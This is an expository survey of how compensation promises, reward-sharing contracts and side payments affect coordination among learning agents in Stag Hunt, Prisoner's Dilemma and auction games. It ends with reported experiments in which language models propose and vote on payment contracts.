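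Limited observation can make compensation very expensive. Zhang and colleagues describe a group hunt in which players move one after another and the hunt ends as soon as someone chooses hare. In other rounds a single player chooses alone, and players can't tell which kind of round they are in. If everyone is choosing hare, a player who switches to stag reveals a failed group hunt only if it moves first. With three players, this happens in one round in 12, so the compensation has to exceed 1.5 in a game whose best payoff is 1. With n players, it has to exceed n/2. The outsider could instead reward players who choose stag alone, but this would be a bonus that the outsider would still owe after everyone had learnt to hunt.

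### When the players have to pay

When one player hunts and the other forages, an outsider's money can cover the hunter's loss, but a promise from the forager only shifts the loss to the forager. In the medium-risk game, if an outsider pays the lone hunter 8 in compensation, the hunter ends up with 2 and the forager with 1. If the forager pays the 8 instead, the forager ends up with −7.

The total payment also depends on how often the payer hunts. When only one of two Hedge learners promises payments, it pays out about 1.3 in total if both start by hunting half the time, but about 15 if both start by hunting 10% of the time. In the second case, the partner learns to hunt well before the payer does, and the payer has to compensate it in the meantime.

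Kolumbus and colleagues show that one player can still fund payments that lead no-regret learners to any chosen combination of actions. The payer needs no reward for playing its own action, because it commits to paying the others a penalty whenever it deviates. Its average cost per round is k(z), minus the most it could gain by deviating, plus a learning cost that shrinks to zero. For joint hunting, only the learning cost remains.

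Outcomes that aren't equilibria are harder to sustain with payments. To sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a single player would have to pay its partner 2 per round, which would reduce its own reward from 3 to 1, the same as it gets from joint defection. Jackson and Wilkie describe a way around this in a similar game: each player pays the other for cooperating. If each promises slightly more than 2, cooperation is strictly dominant, the payments cancel and both players keep their 3, but both must be willing to make the promise.

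## Committing to share rewards

A compensation promise has to name the actions that trigger it. Reward sharing doesn't. Before play begins, each agent commits to hand over a fixed fraction of whatever it earns. In the simplest version, which Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) call reward exchange, every agent keeps a fraction s of its reward and splits the rest equally among the others. If the game pays agent i the amount u_i, it ends up with

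s u_i + ((1 − s)/(n − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} u_j,

where n is the number of agents. The total is unchanged. If two agents each keep half, both receive (u_1 + u_2)/2. Each still maximises its own income, but that income is now the average of the two rewards.

Peysakhovich and Lerer build the same objective directly into an agent. Their prosocial agent maximises (1 − α) times its own reward plus α times its partner's, so α = 1/2 weighs the two equally. Two selfish agents that each hand over a fraction α of their rewards have these same objectives. As Willis and colleagues point out, built-in preferences do not specify where the additional reward comes from, whereas a sharing contract only redistributes the game's rewards.

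A contract can't easily make just one of two agents prosocial. An agent that gives away a third of its reward still has an incentive to maximize that reward, while the recipient gains an incentive to help the giver. For one agent to weigh both rewards equally while its partner stays selfish, the partner would have to give away all of its own reward and receive nothing in return, which would leave it no reason to prefer one action over another.

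### Half shares in the Stag Hunt

With half shares, the medium-risk game (r = −6) becomes:

| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 2, 2 | −2.5, −2.5 |
| **Forage** | −2.5, −2.5 | 1, 1 |

If the partner hunts with probability q, hunting yields 2q − 2.5(1 − q) and foraging yields −2.5q + (1 − q). Hunting is at least as good when 8q ≥ 3.5, so the hunting threshold falls from 0.875 to 0.4375. In general, if each agent hands over a fraction α of its reward, the threshold falls from p\* to (1 − α)p\*.

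The next table gives the thresholds for all three games and the share at which each threshold reaches one half. Beyond that share, hunting is risk-dominant. The last two columns show results from the simple gradient model in the first section, with uniformly random starting points.

| Game | Threshold, no sharing | Threshold, half shares | Share that brings it to 1/2 | Pairs that end up hunting, no sharing | Pairs that end up hunting, half shares |
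|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.750 | 0.375 | 33% | 12.5% | 71.9% |
| Medium risk | 0.875 | 0.438 | 43% | 3.1% | 61.7% |
| High risk | 0.917 | 0.458 | 45% | 1.4% | 58.0% |

Half shares also remove the exploration trap for willing hunters. Against a willing partner who explores 30% of the time, hunting now yields about 1.3, while foraging yields about −2.0.

But joint foraging is still an equilibrium under a sharing contract, because a player who switches to hunting alone goes from 1 to −2.5. The forager has only 1 to share, which barely helps a hunter who has lost 6. A compensation promise of 8 removes this equilibrium because the forager gives the hunter far more than it earned in that round.

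The threshold reaches zero only if the agents swap their entire rewards. Even then, a player whose partner forages is indifferent, since the partner gets 1 either way. A very large share could still work if the agents also explore. A partner who favours foraging but explores 30% of the time hunts in 15% of rounds, and the medium-risk threshold drops below 15% once each agent hands over more than 83% of its reward. Two foragers would then both learn to hunt, if they did so before exploration faded. Peysakhovich and Lerer are wary of values of α above one half, because an agent with such a value may hurt itself by more than it helps its partner.

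### When sharing removes the bad equilibrium

Peysakhovich and Lerer's theorem covers a wider class of Stag Hunts. Let h be the payoff for hunting together, c for foraging while the partner hunts, m for foraging together and g for hunting alone. The theorem requires h > c ≥ m > g. Under that condition, an agent with prosociality α has the threshold

[(m − g) − α(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c).

This falls as α rises and reaches zero at α = (m − g)/(c − g), which is at most 1. The basin of joint hunting therefore grows with either player's prosociality, and if either player's α is at least this large, joint hunting is the only outcome that attracts learners from the interior of the space of starting points. The result extends to symmetric games with more actions if all the pure equilibria are symmetric and every pair of actions forms a Stag Hunt of this kind.

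In Wang and colleagues' games, c and m are both 1, so the critical value is 1 and the second half of the theorem guarantees very little. It guarantees more when a forager does better with a hunting partner than with a foraging one. In Willis and colleagues' Stag Hunt, for example, the critical value is only 1/3. That game pays 4 for hunting together, 3 for foraging while the partner hunts, 1 for foraging together and 0 for hunting alone.

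The two cases differ in how a lone hunter affects the total. In Willis and colleagues' game, a player who switches from joint foraging to hunting raises the total from 2 to 3. In the medium-risk game, the same switch lowers it from 2 to −5. Agents with half shares care only about the total, so they will leave joint foraging one at a time in the first game but not in the second. This matches the formula, in which the critical value is below one half exactly when c + g exceeds 2m.

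By this test, the Prisoner's Dilemma is easier than the Stag Hunt. Each additional cooperator raises the total reward, from 2 to 5 and then to 6. If both players give each other 40% of their rewards, defecting against a cooperator yields 0.6 × 5 = 3, the same as cooperating. Against a defector, cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. If they share slightly more, cooperation is strictly dominant.

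In Assurance and Pure Coordination, sharing changes nothing because the two players already receive the same reward in every cell. In Bach or Stravinsky, if each player gives the other half of their reward, both receive 1.5 when they attend the same concert, whichever it is. They no longer disagree about the composer, but they still have to pick the same one.

### Experiments with prosocial agents

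Selfish softmax agents coordinated poorly in Peysakhovich and Lerer's two-player Stag Hunts. Making both agents prosocial (α = 1/2) helped them hunt together. Making only one prosocial helped almost as much, though neither change guaranteed success.

A lone prosocial agent helps less in the simple gradient model. At medium risk, its threshold is 0.4375 and the selfish agent's is 0.875. If they learn at the same rate, they end up hunting when their starting probabilities of hunting add up to more than 1.3125, the sum of the thresholds. That happens from 24% of random starting points, compared with 3% for two selfish agents and 62% for two prosocial ones. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that the size of the improvement depends on the learning rule and the payoffs, so the finding that one prosocial agent is nearly enough may not hold in every Stag Hunt.

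Further experiments used groups of five in which each agent picks one action and plays it against all its neighbours. In a star network, where four agents are linked only to a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone would hunt. In a fully connected group, a single agent had little influence over the outcome.

Their weakest-link game was even harder. It is a five-player version of the lowest-effort game in the previous section, with efforts from 0 to 5 and different multiples of the lowest effort as the reward. Coordination on the highest effort remained poor even when all five agents were prosocial and the multiple was large. This may be because a player who raises its effort alone helps nobody, so even a prosocial player needs the others to raise theirs too. If the multiple is 2, a selfish player choosing between two adjacent levels should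 pick the higher one only if there is at least a 50% chance that all four others do, which requires each of them to do so about 84% of the time. If the players pool all their rewards, a 10% chance is enough, but each of the others must still pick the higher level about 56% of the time.

In games played on a grid, how much one prosocial agent helped depended on whether its partner could easily discover the better outcome. In one game, a young plant gives a reward of 1 to whoever picks it, while a mature plant gives 2 to both players. One prosocial agent helped here because an agent that waits makes it easy for its partner to learn to wait. In another game, a stag chases the nearest player and gores anyone who meets it alone. The chased agent tends to step on the stag by accident when its partner is elsewhere, so even a prosocial agent learns to keep away, and having only one helped little.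 When both are prosocial, each also has a reason to protect the other from being gored.

### How much reward can an agent keep?

Willis and colleagues define the symmetrical self-interest level as the largest fraction of its own reward that every agent can keep while cooperation remains at least as good as defection, whatever the others do. This level is 60% in the Prisoner's Dilemma above and two thirds in their Stag Hunt.

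The measure doesn't apply to the low-, medium- and high-risk games, because it is defined only for games in which an agent that switches to cooperating always raises the total payoff, and a lone hunter in these games lowers it. An older measure, from *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011), is the smallest fraction of the total that must be added to each player's payoff to make a best outcome an equilibrium. It is zero in any Stag Hunt, because the best outcome, joint hunting, is already an equilibrium. So neither measure distinguishes r = −2 from r = −10. For games with a good and a bad equilibrium, the hunting threshold under sharing is more informative.

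Where the self-interest level does apply, it shows that sharing becomes harder in larger groups. If everyone plays Willis and colleagues' Stag Hunt with everyone else and receives the average, the level is 2/(n + 1), which is 50% for three agents and 18% for ten. It falls because each agent's choice affects many others slightly, and each of them has only a small share to offer in return. The same dilution occurs in the medium-risk game. If each agent keeps half its reward, the threshold is 0.583 for three agents and 0.656 for four. Lowering it to 0.4375 requires each agent to keep no more than 1/n of its reward.

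Players can keep more of their rewards if they share only with the players who affect them. In a ring where each player's payoff depends on only one neighbour, each player can keep two thirds of its reward by sharing only with that neighbour, however large the ring is. Willis and colleagues find the best set of shares with a linear program, but its size grows exponentially with the number of players. Solving one test game took 0.02 seconds for eight players and 86 seconds for 17.

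In games with many steps, researchers have to estimate the self-interest level by training agents. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained selfish agents, then reduced in stages the fraction of its own reward that each agent kept. They looked for the largest fraction at which the group's reward was statistically no worse than the best they observed. This test is demanding because the agents have to escape a selfish outcome they have already settled into.

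In Commons Harvest, a seven-agent game much like Lupu and Precup's Harvest, the group earned 295 on average when each agent kept 33% of its reward and 540 when each kept 29%, so the estimated level lies between 29% and 33%. Even when agents keep 29% and split the rest among the other six, an apple is still worth 2.5 times as much to the agent that picks it as to any other. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if someone cleans the river, the estimated level was between 25% and 29%. One agent there only cleaned, and its only reward was its share of what the others earned. In a third game, about mushrooms, sharing didn't improve results, and further tests showed that the game wasn't a social dilemma.

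These estimates come from five training runs per game and depend on where learning begins. When agents hadn't first learnt to be selfish, they reached cooperation while keeping slightly more of their rewards than the estimated level, though more slowly. Escaping a bad outcome can therefore require more sharing than avoiding it.

### When agents share too much

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether pooling all rewards is the safest way to align agents with the group. It varies how much an agent gains from another agent's reward relative to its own, across nine environments. The table shows the average return in three of them.

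| Weight on another agent's reward | Clean Up | Coop Mining | Gift Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no sharing) | 0 | 446 | 105 |
| 0.25 | 1,260 | 727 | 184 |
| 0.5 | 1,780 | 741 | 299 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 | 729 | 342 |
| 1 (full pooling) | 970 | 726 | 505 |

Coop Mining is the closest of the three to a Stag Hunt because agents can mine iron alone or coordinate to mine more valuable gold. A sharing weight of 0.25 was enough there, and more sharing made almost no difference. In Gift Refinement, where tokens become more valuable when agents give them away, only full pooling of rewards worked well.

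In Clean Up, agents got the highest return halfway between keeping their own rewards and pooling them fully, and full pooling nearly halved that return. With pooled rewards, an agent finds it hard to tell which of its own actions produced the reward, and it can also benefit from the others' work without contributing. Returns varied widely between runs (the standard deviation was 340 at the best setting), but the 2025 estimate for Clean Up also corresponds to a weight of about one half. The two papers share several researchers, so this isn't fully independent confirmation. The problems with pooling should be much milder in the two-player Stag Hunt, because each agent's action has a large effect on both rewards.

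### Letting agents learn their shares

*D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) lets the agents learn what fraction to share. Each agent divides its whole reward among itself and the others, so the total is conserved, and it starts by keeping 99%. Every so often, it tries a small random change to this split for several training steps. If its results get worse during the trial, it moves the split in the opposite direction; otherwise it leaves the split alone.

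Gemp and colleagues derive this rule from the price of anarchy, which compares the worst equilibrium with the best possible outcome. In one of their tests, four drivers have a 65-minute commute until a new shortcut opens and they all take it, which lengthens the commute to 80 minutes. D3C brought their average commute close to the best possible. It also brought agents close to the fully cooperative return in Coins, a game where an agent can take the other's coins, but the other loses twice what the taker gains. The agents sometimes lapsed into taking each other's coins before returning to cooperation.

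Those are mostly games in which selfish learning visibly makes things worse. A Stag Hunt is different, because agents can earn more as they move towards foraging. Two identical agents that each hunt with probability p in the medium-risk game earn 8p² − 7p + 1 each. As p falls, this amount shrinks until p = 0.4375 and then grows. A selfish pair that starts below 0.4375 therefore earns steadily more as it moves towards foraging, and nothing triggers D3C to change the mix. A pair that starts between 0.4375 and 0.875 loses reward at first, so D3C can respond. These are exactly the identical pairs that half shares would switch from foraging to hunting, but D3C starts with shares of 1% and has to increase them before p falls too far.

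This calculation is new and assumes exact gradients. Real trials are noisy, so a chance loss could change the mix at any time. Willis and colleagues raise the related objection that agents may fail to settle on the same equilibrium even when D3C makes every equilibrium equally good.

### Commitment and its risks

A sharing contract has to bind agents in the rounds when they would rather leave it. In the medium-risk game, if one player hunts alone and each player gives half its reward to the other, the forager's reward falls from 1 to −2.5. A court or the training environment could enforce the contract, as with a compensation promise. Willis and colleagues also suggest self-executing code, or programs that agents can inspect before they agree.

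As with other transfers, agents need this enforcement only during learning in the Stag Hunt, but permanently in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents that behave alike also transfer equal amounts of reward to each other on average during learning, unlike when only one player promises compensation.

Built-in prosociality carries a risk that a mutual contract reduces. A prosocial agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates even with a selfish defector and gets 0, when it could have had 1 by defecting. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn about partners that don't adapt. If a partner in the medium-risk game always hunts half the time, a prosocial agent hunts too, and its own reward averages −2 instead of the 1 it would get from foraging. Under half shares, hunting is better for the agent than foraging, averaging −0.25 rather than −0.75, but both are worse than the 1 it would get from foraging without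 the contract.

Outside Stag Hunts, caring about others can make the worst equilibrium worse. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) studies players who put a weight α on the total cost and 1 − α on their own. In congestion games, where a road or machine gets slower as more players use it, the worst equilibrium can have a total cost up to (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) times the optimum. That limit rises from 2.5 for selfish players to 3 for fully altruistic ones. An altruist may stay with a poor choice because switching would inconvenience others, so some bad arrangements that selfish players would abandon become stable.

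For the best equilibrium, however, the bound improves with altruism. The cost is at most 2/(1 + α) times the optimum, and this factor falls from 2 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1. Altruism also improves the worst equilibrium in some simpler congestion games, where everyone chooses a single resource from the same list. These results are worst cases over whole classes of games, so they don't predict the effect of sharing in a particular game.

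## Would self-interested agents offer the right payments?

A compensation promise can make joint hunting the only equilibrium, and players who understand the promise never have to pay. But players who choose their own promises may prefer ones that benefit themselves at the others' expense.

### Promise first, then play

Jackson and Wilkie study a two-stage game. First, the players announce at the same time what they will pay one another for each combination of actions. Then they see the promises and choose their actions. Promises are binding and can be of any size, but a player can only promise to give money, not to take it. In equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its promises, and the actions that follow any set of promises are themselves an equilibrium.

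For two-player games, Jackson and Wilkie define a player's solo payoff as the most that player could secure if only that player could make promises. If a promise leaves several equilibria, the worst one for the promiser counts. They prove that when both players can make promises, a pure equilibrium of the original game survives with its payoffs unchanged exactly when it gives each player at least their solo payoff.

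For one half of the proof, suppose an equilibrium gives both players at least their solo payoffs, and they plan to play it without promises. If one player makes a surprise promise, both can switch to whichever equilibrium of the changed game is worst for that player. That player then gets no more than its solo payoff, so it gains nothing from the promise.

For the other half, suppose a player expects less than its solo payoff. It can promise to hand back any money its partner promises, which cancels those promises, and then add the promise it would have made on its own. This gets it arbitrarily close to its solo payoff, so the original plan was not an equilibrium.

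In the medium-risk Stag Hunt, a player can secure 2 by promising compensation of 8. It can't secure more, because 2 is its best payoff in the game and it can only give money away. Each player's solo payoff is therefore 2. Joint hunting meets this standard, but joint foraging pays only 1. The same is true at low and high risk, where only the compensation differs.

The table shows the results of the test for all five games. The solo payoffs are new calculations, except for Assurance, which Jackson and Wilkie use as an example.

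| Game | Solo payoff for each player | Sum of solo payoffs | Largest total in the game | Pure equilibria that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 4 | 4 | Joint hunting |
| Assurance | 2 | 4 | 4 | The better one |
| Pure Coordination | 1 | 2 | 2 | Both |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2 | 4 | 3 | Neither |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 8 | 6 | None |

In the Stag Hunt, joint hunting survives even if neither player promises anything, while joint foraging fails because either player could profit by breaking it up.

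In Bach or Stravinsky, each player can secure its favourite concert by promising a payment. Suppose the player who prefers Bach promises to pay its partner 3 if the partner goes to Bach while the first player goes to Stravinsky. The partner then prefers Bach whatever the first player does, so both go to Bach and nobody pays. But the partner can also promise to pay the first player 3 for the same mismatch, to draw it to Stravinsky. Equal promises cancel out, and either player can secure its favourite concert by promising over 2 more than the other.

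Since the two solo payoffs add up to 4 and the players can earn at most 3 between them, no fixed pair of promises can satisfy both. Any equilibrium must therefore involve randomly chosen promises. Without promises, going to either concert together was an equilibrium with the largest possible total, so allowing promises makes the game harder to settle.

### When promises do harm

Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was possible if each player promised the other slightly more than 2 for cooperating. Jackson and Wilkie's test shows why self-interested players wouldn't both do this. Suppose one player expects its partner to make that promise. It can cancel the promise and instead offer the partner 1.1 for cooperating while it defects:

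| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 3.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

The promiser now defects whatever its partner does, and the partner gets more by cooperating and taking the payment of 1.1. The promiser gets 3.9 instead of 3, although the total falls from 6 to 5. The partner could do the same, so the pair of generous promises isn't stable.

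The result depends on the payoffs. Jackson and Wilkie find that cooperation can be an equilibrium when each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets 0. A defector could still pay its partner 1 to cooperate, but it would then keep only 3, the same as it gets from mutual cooperation.

A promise can also work as a threat. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, give an example based on Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight:

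| | Partner swerves | Partner goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Go straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The best total is 3, when the row player swerves and its partner goes straight. This is an equilibrium even without payments. But the row player can promise to pay 20 if that outcome occurs. Swerving would then leave it with −19, so it goes straight whatever its partner does, and the partner does best by swerving. The row player gets 2 instead of 1 and never pays the 20, but the total falls to 2.

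Jackson and Wilkie argue that letting players announce their promises in turn wouldn't remove the problem, as long as each can respond to the other. They suggest that where unrestricted promises lead to bad outcomes, we should expect people to restrict contracts or bring in third parties.

### Three or more players

With three or more players, every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium outcome. Any outcome that gives every player at least as much as some original equilibrium can also be one.

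With three or more players, a player can commit itself in a way that no single other player can undo. Suppose a player promises to pay each of the others a large sum M if it takes a certain action itself. With two players, the partner can cancel this by promising M back. With three, a player who wants to cancel it must pay 2M and receives only M. The other two could afford to cancel it if they acted together, and Jackson and Wilkie note that allowing such coalitions would bring back much of the two-player result.

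In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players can add a third party who takes no action and only receives or pays money, such as someone who holds their deposits. The theorem for three players then applies, and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium outcome.

This is a problem for the Stag Hunt, because joint foraging can also be an equilibrium. Suppose each of three players promises to pay both others a large sum if it hunts. All three forage, nobody pays, and no player can afford to offset another's promises. Without these promises, one player could break up joint foraging by promising to top up the others' payoffs to 2 whenever they hunted. It is hard to see why players would lock themselves into foraging, but once they have, no player can gain by changing its own promises. Adding a third party to the two-player game has the same drawback.

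### Contracts that need consent

Another way to restrict promises is to let recipients refuse them. Yamada (2003), in *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments*, shows that the right to refuse isn't enough by itself. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can refuse its partner's money and make the same kind of exploitative offer as before.

Yamada gets a better result by linking the promises. Each player's acceptance can depend on what everyone has promised, and all the promises can lapse if anyone refuses a payment. The players can then reach any outcome, with any division of its total payoff, as long as each gets at least as much as in some equilibrium of the original game. This works for any number of players. If nobody ends up with a negative payoff, it works even when players can pay only out of what they earn in the game.

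Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma meets Yamada's condition. Joint foraging in the Stag Hunt also meets it, because it gives both players exactly what they get in an equilibrium of the original game. Linked contracts therefore make cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma but no longer rule out the bad equilibrium in the Stag Hunt.

In *Efficiency in strategic form games*, Li and Schweinzer consider a contract that applies one sharing rule to every outcome. A randomly chosen player proposes the rule, and it takes effect only if everyone agrees. The simplest rule splits the total payoff equally. In one of their examples, two cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 4 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while its partner gets 1. With equal shares, both players get 3.5 when only one defects. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one, so the contract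 turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into a coordination game.

Li and Schweinzer also describe a result by Tore Ellingsen and Elena Paltseva on agreements that both parties must accept. Players can reach the efficient outcome if they have to take part in the contracting, but inefficiency may persist if they can stay out.

#### One agent proposes

*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and Damani, 2024) tests a simpler procedure. One agent proposes a binding contract that moves reward between agents under stated conditions, and the others accept or refuse. If they refuse, everyone plays the original game.

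By the main theorem, every subgame-perfect equilibrium then produces the largest possible total reward. The theorem assumes that agents can observe the full state of the game and that the set of possible contracts is rich enough. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), an earlier version of the work, explains that the result also depends on having a single proposer.

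The medium-risk Stag Hunt shows how this works. Suppose both agents expect to forage if the partner refuses. The proposer can offer a contract with two clauses:

- If both hunt, the partner pays the proposer 0.9.
- If the partner hunts while the proposer forages, the proposer pays the partner 8.

Hunting now gives the partner 1.1 or 2, and foraging gives it 1, so it hunts whatever the proposer does. The proposer hunts too and gets 2.9. The partner expects only 1 if it refuses the contract, so it accepts. Joint foraging isn't stable here, because the proposer could always gain by offering such a contract.

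However, the proposer takes nearly all of the gain. If n agents would otherwise all forage, it has to leave each of the others only slightly more than 1, so it can keep almost n + 1, which is 3 in a pair, 5 in a group of four and 9 in a group of eight. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also points out that this type of contract can rule out inefficient outcomes but leave rewards very unequal.

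The tests of formal contracts include a Stag Hunt with two, four and eight agents, and simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. Larger groups create a problem for learners that the theorem leaves out. If everyone must accept and agents explore 30% of the time, even a contract that suits everyone passes only 85% of the time with two agents, 61% with four and 32% with eight. Learners in larger groups therefore have fewer chances to find out what a good contract is worth.

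#### Small steps

Geffner and colleagues keep Jackson and Wilkie's unilateral promises but limit their size. Players make promises over several rounds, and in each round a player can add at most a small amount δ to what it will give another player or destroy in any one outcome. After each round the players vote on whether to continue, and a single vote to stop ends the process. They then choose their actions with all the promises in force.

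In one of their examples, each player chooses A or B:

| | Partner takes A | Partner takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Take A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **Take B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to take A, although their payoffs would total 7 if both took B. With unlimited promises, the row player would offer its partner just enough to make B worth choosing when the row player also chooses B. The partner would end up with about −2, worse than the 0 it started with.

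With promises limited to 1 per round, the row player can promise 1 for joint B in each of six rounds, which brings the payoffs for joint B to 4 and 3. If it stops early or promises something else, both players play A and get nothing. This threat works because a promise of 1 is too small to stop joint A from being an equilibrium.

The general theorem requires a starting equilibrium that small changes in the payoffs can't remove. For some limit δ, the players can then reach the largest total payoff and divide it in any way that leaves each strictly better off than in that equilibrium. Geffner and colleagues don't claim that players will necessarily find a way to do this. They suggest agreeing on a default division, such as equal shares of the gain, so that players don't get stuck arguing over how to split it.

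Small steps can also fail to prevent joint foraging in the Stag Hunt. At medium risk, a promise has to exceed 7 to break up joint foraging. If the limit is below 7, both players can vote to stop after the first round and forage, whatever either has just promised. Neither gains by voting to continue, because the other's vote is enough to end the process. Large unilateral promises rule out joint foraging in the two-player game, but they also let players exploit each other elsewhere.

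### Users who set payments for learning agents

In Kolumbus and colleagues' model, users choose the payments and their agents do the learning. Each user has a no-regret agent that plays the game many times. Before play starts, the user sets a payment policy, which specifies what the agent will pay the others after each combination of actions. The agents learn from their rewards, including payments, while the users care only about their average reward over a very long run.

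In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection gives each user 1/3. If the first agent defects while the second cooperates, their users get 2 and 0. The first user can set its agent to pay slightly more than 1/3 whenever the second agent cooperates. The second agent then learns to cooperate while the first keeps defecting. The users end up with almost 5/3 and slightly more than 1/3, so both gain. There is a similar equilibrium in which the second user pays, but the users' total payoff is only 1 instead of 2 because the game isn't symmetric.

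This seems to conflict with Jackson and Wilkie, whose players would overturn such an arrangement. But Kolumbus and colleagues cap payments, which can protect a commitment. If the first user promises the maximum payment whenever its own agent cooperates, the second user can at most return that amount, and then has nothing left to persuade the first agent to cooperate.

With two users, every equilibrium of the payment game gives each user at least as much as they would get without payments. A user who did worse could return all the payments they received and make no others, which would put the agents back in the original game. This guarantee doesn't hold with three or more users, because a user can't cancel payments between two others.

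A single user can also gain by paying for the best outcome. If that outcome is already an equilibrium and the agents would otherwise do worse, at least one user always gains by steering them there. In the Stag Hunt, if the agents would otherwise forage, either user can raise their own long-run reward from 1 to 2 by setting a compensation policy, so making no payments is not an equilibrium between the users.

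If the best outcome isn't an equilibrium, the gain has to cover what the other players could get by deviating. Write y for the best outcome and x for what the agents do without payments. User i gains by paying for y exactly when

total at y − total at x > Σ_{j≠i} (j's best payoff against the others' actions in y − j's payoff at x).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1, both sides equal 4 (6 − 2 on the left and 5 − 1 on the right), so a lone payer again gains nothing from mutual cooperation. But it has reason to pay its partner slightly more than 1 to cooperate while its own agent defects. The payer then gets almost 4, and the total is 5, which is higher than under mutual defection but below the maximum.

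These results assume that users know the game and keep their policies fixed until the agents have learnt. Kolumbus and colleagues don't model how users come to choose equilibrium policies, and that choice could itself be a coordination problem. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each user would rather be the one who pays.

### When outsiders lose

A payment between two agents is zero-sum for that pair, but it can affect someone else. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose one bidder values the item at 10 and the other at 8. If both bid their true values, the first wins and pays 8, gaining 2.

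Now let the first bidder's user set this policy:

- If its agent bids 10, it pays the other agent 0.1 for bidding zero.
- If its agent bids anything else, it pays the other agent a very large sum.

The second rule makes 10 the only sensible bid for the first agent. The other agent can't win profitably against a bid of 10, so it learns to bid zero and collect the 0.1. The first agent then gets the item at a price of zero and ends up with 9.9 after paying the 0.1. The seller, who would have received 8, gets nothing.

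Kolumbus and colleagues prove that this works for any number of bidders if the two highest values differ. After the early rounds, in which the agents are still learning, the seller earns nothing. The policy is an approximate equilibrium, meaning no user can gain more than a tiny amount by changing its payments. The item still goes to the bidder who values it most, so the total including the seller is unchanged and only the seller loses.

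In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, the effect is smaller but still large. The best simple policy for the higher-value bidder is to pay the other bidder half of that bidder's value whenever the other bids zero. With values of 10 and 8, that payment is 4. By the paper's formulas, the bidders gain 3.6 and 4 on average, compared with 2 and 0 without payments. The seller's revenue falls from 8 to at most 2.4. The item also sometimes goes to the bidder who values it less, which wastes about 9% of the possible value in the worst case.

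The result for first-price auctions covers a narrower class of learners, which favour actions that have done well on average so far. In simulations over 100,000 auctions, Hedge agents' bids closely matched the predictions.

Jackson and Wilkie find something similar between two firms that compete on price. Each firm can promise that if it undercuts its rival while the rival keeps its price high, it will pay the rival half of the monopoly profit. Neither firm then gains by undercutting, so both charge the monopoly price. This is efficient for the two firms, but their customers pay more. A transfer that raises the players' total payoff may therefore not be an improvement once everyone it affects is counted.

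### People and language models

People offer conditional payments without a designer's help. Jackson and Wilkie mention donors to public radio who promise to match other people's gifts, and employers who match their staff's donations to charity. These examples don't show that people choose the promises that would produce the best total. In Jackson and Wilkie's donation game, a donor gains by replacing a simple matching offer with one that gets the other donor to contribute alone.

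Language models can read a description of a game and write a contract for it, so they don't need thousands of rounds to learn what a promise means. Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues ran an early test in Minecraft and found preliminary evidence that contracts improved the outcome (*Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, 2023).

Tewolde and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning) to maximise their own points. The games were a Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers have a reason to keep undercutting each other.

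In the contract condition, each model proposed a contract of zero-sum payments that depended on the players' actions. The models then voted for the proposals they approved of. The winning contract took effect only if all of them accepted it. They then played the game once. Other conditions used repeated play, information about partners' past behaviour, or a mediator that acted for the players who chose to delegate to it.

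The table shows the average result across the four games, where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Condition | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Partners' past behaviour, with more detail | 0.23 | Not measured |
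| Partners' past behaviour, with less detail | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts did best in the mixed population, partly because one good proposal was enough for the whole group. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did, compared with 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The trust game was harder, and most models succeeded only 50% to 67% of the time.

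The gains were uneven, as contract theory would suggest. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated without payments. Claude averaged 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes too nice to models that occasionally defected. Claude's results varied widely, and the researchers ran each combination of models only three times, so the averages across games are more reliable than individual models' scores.

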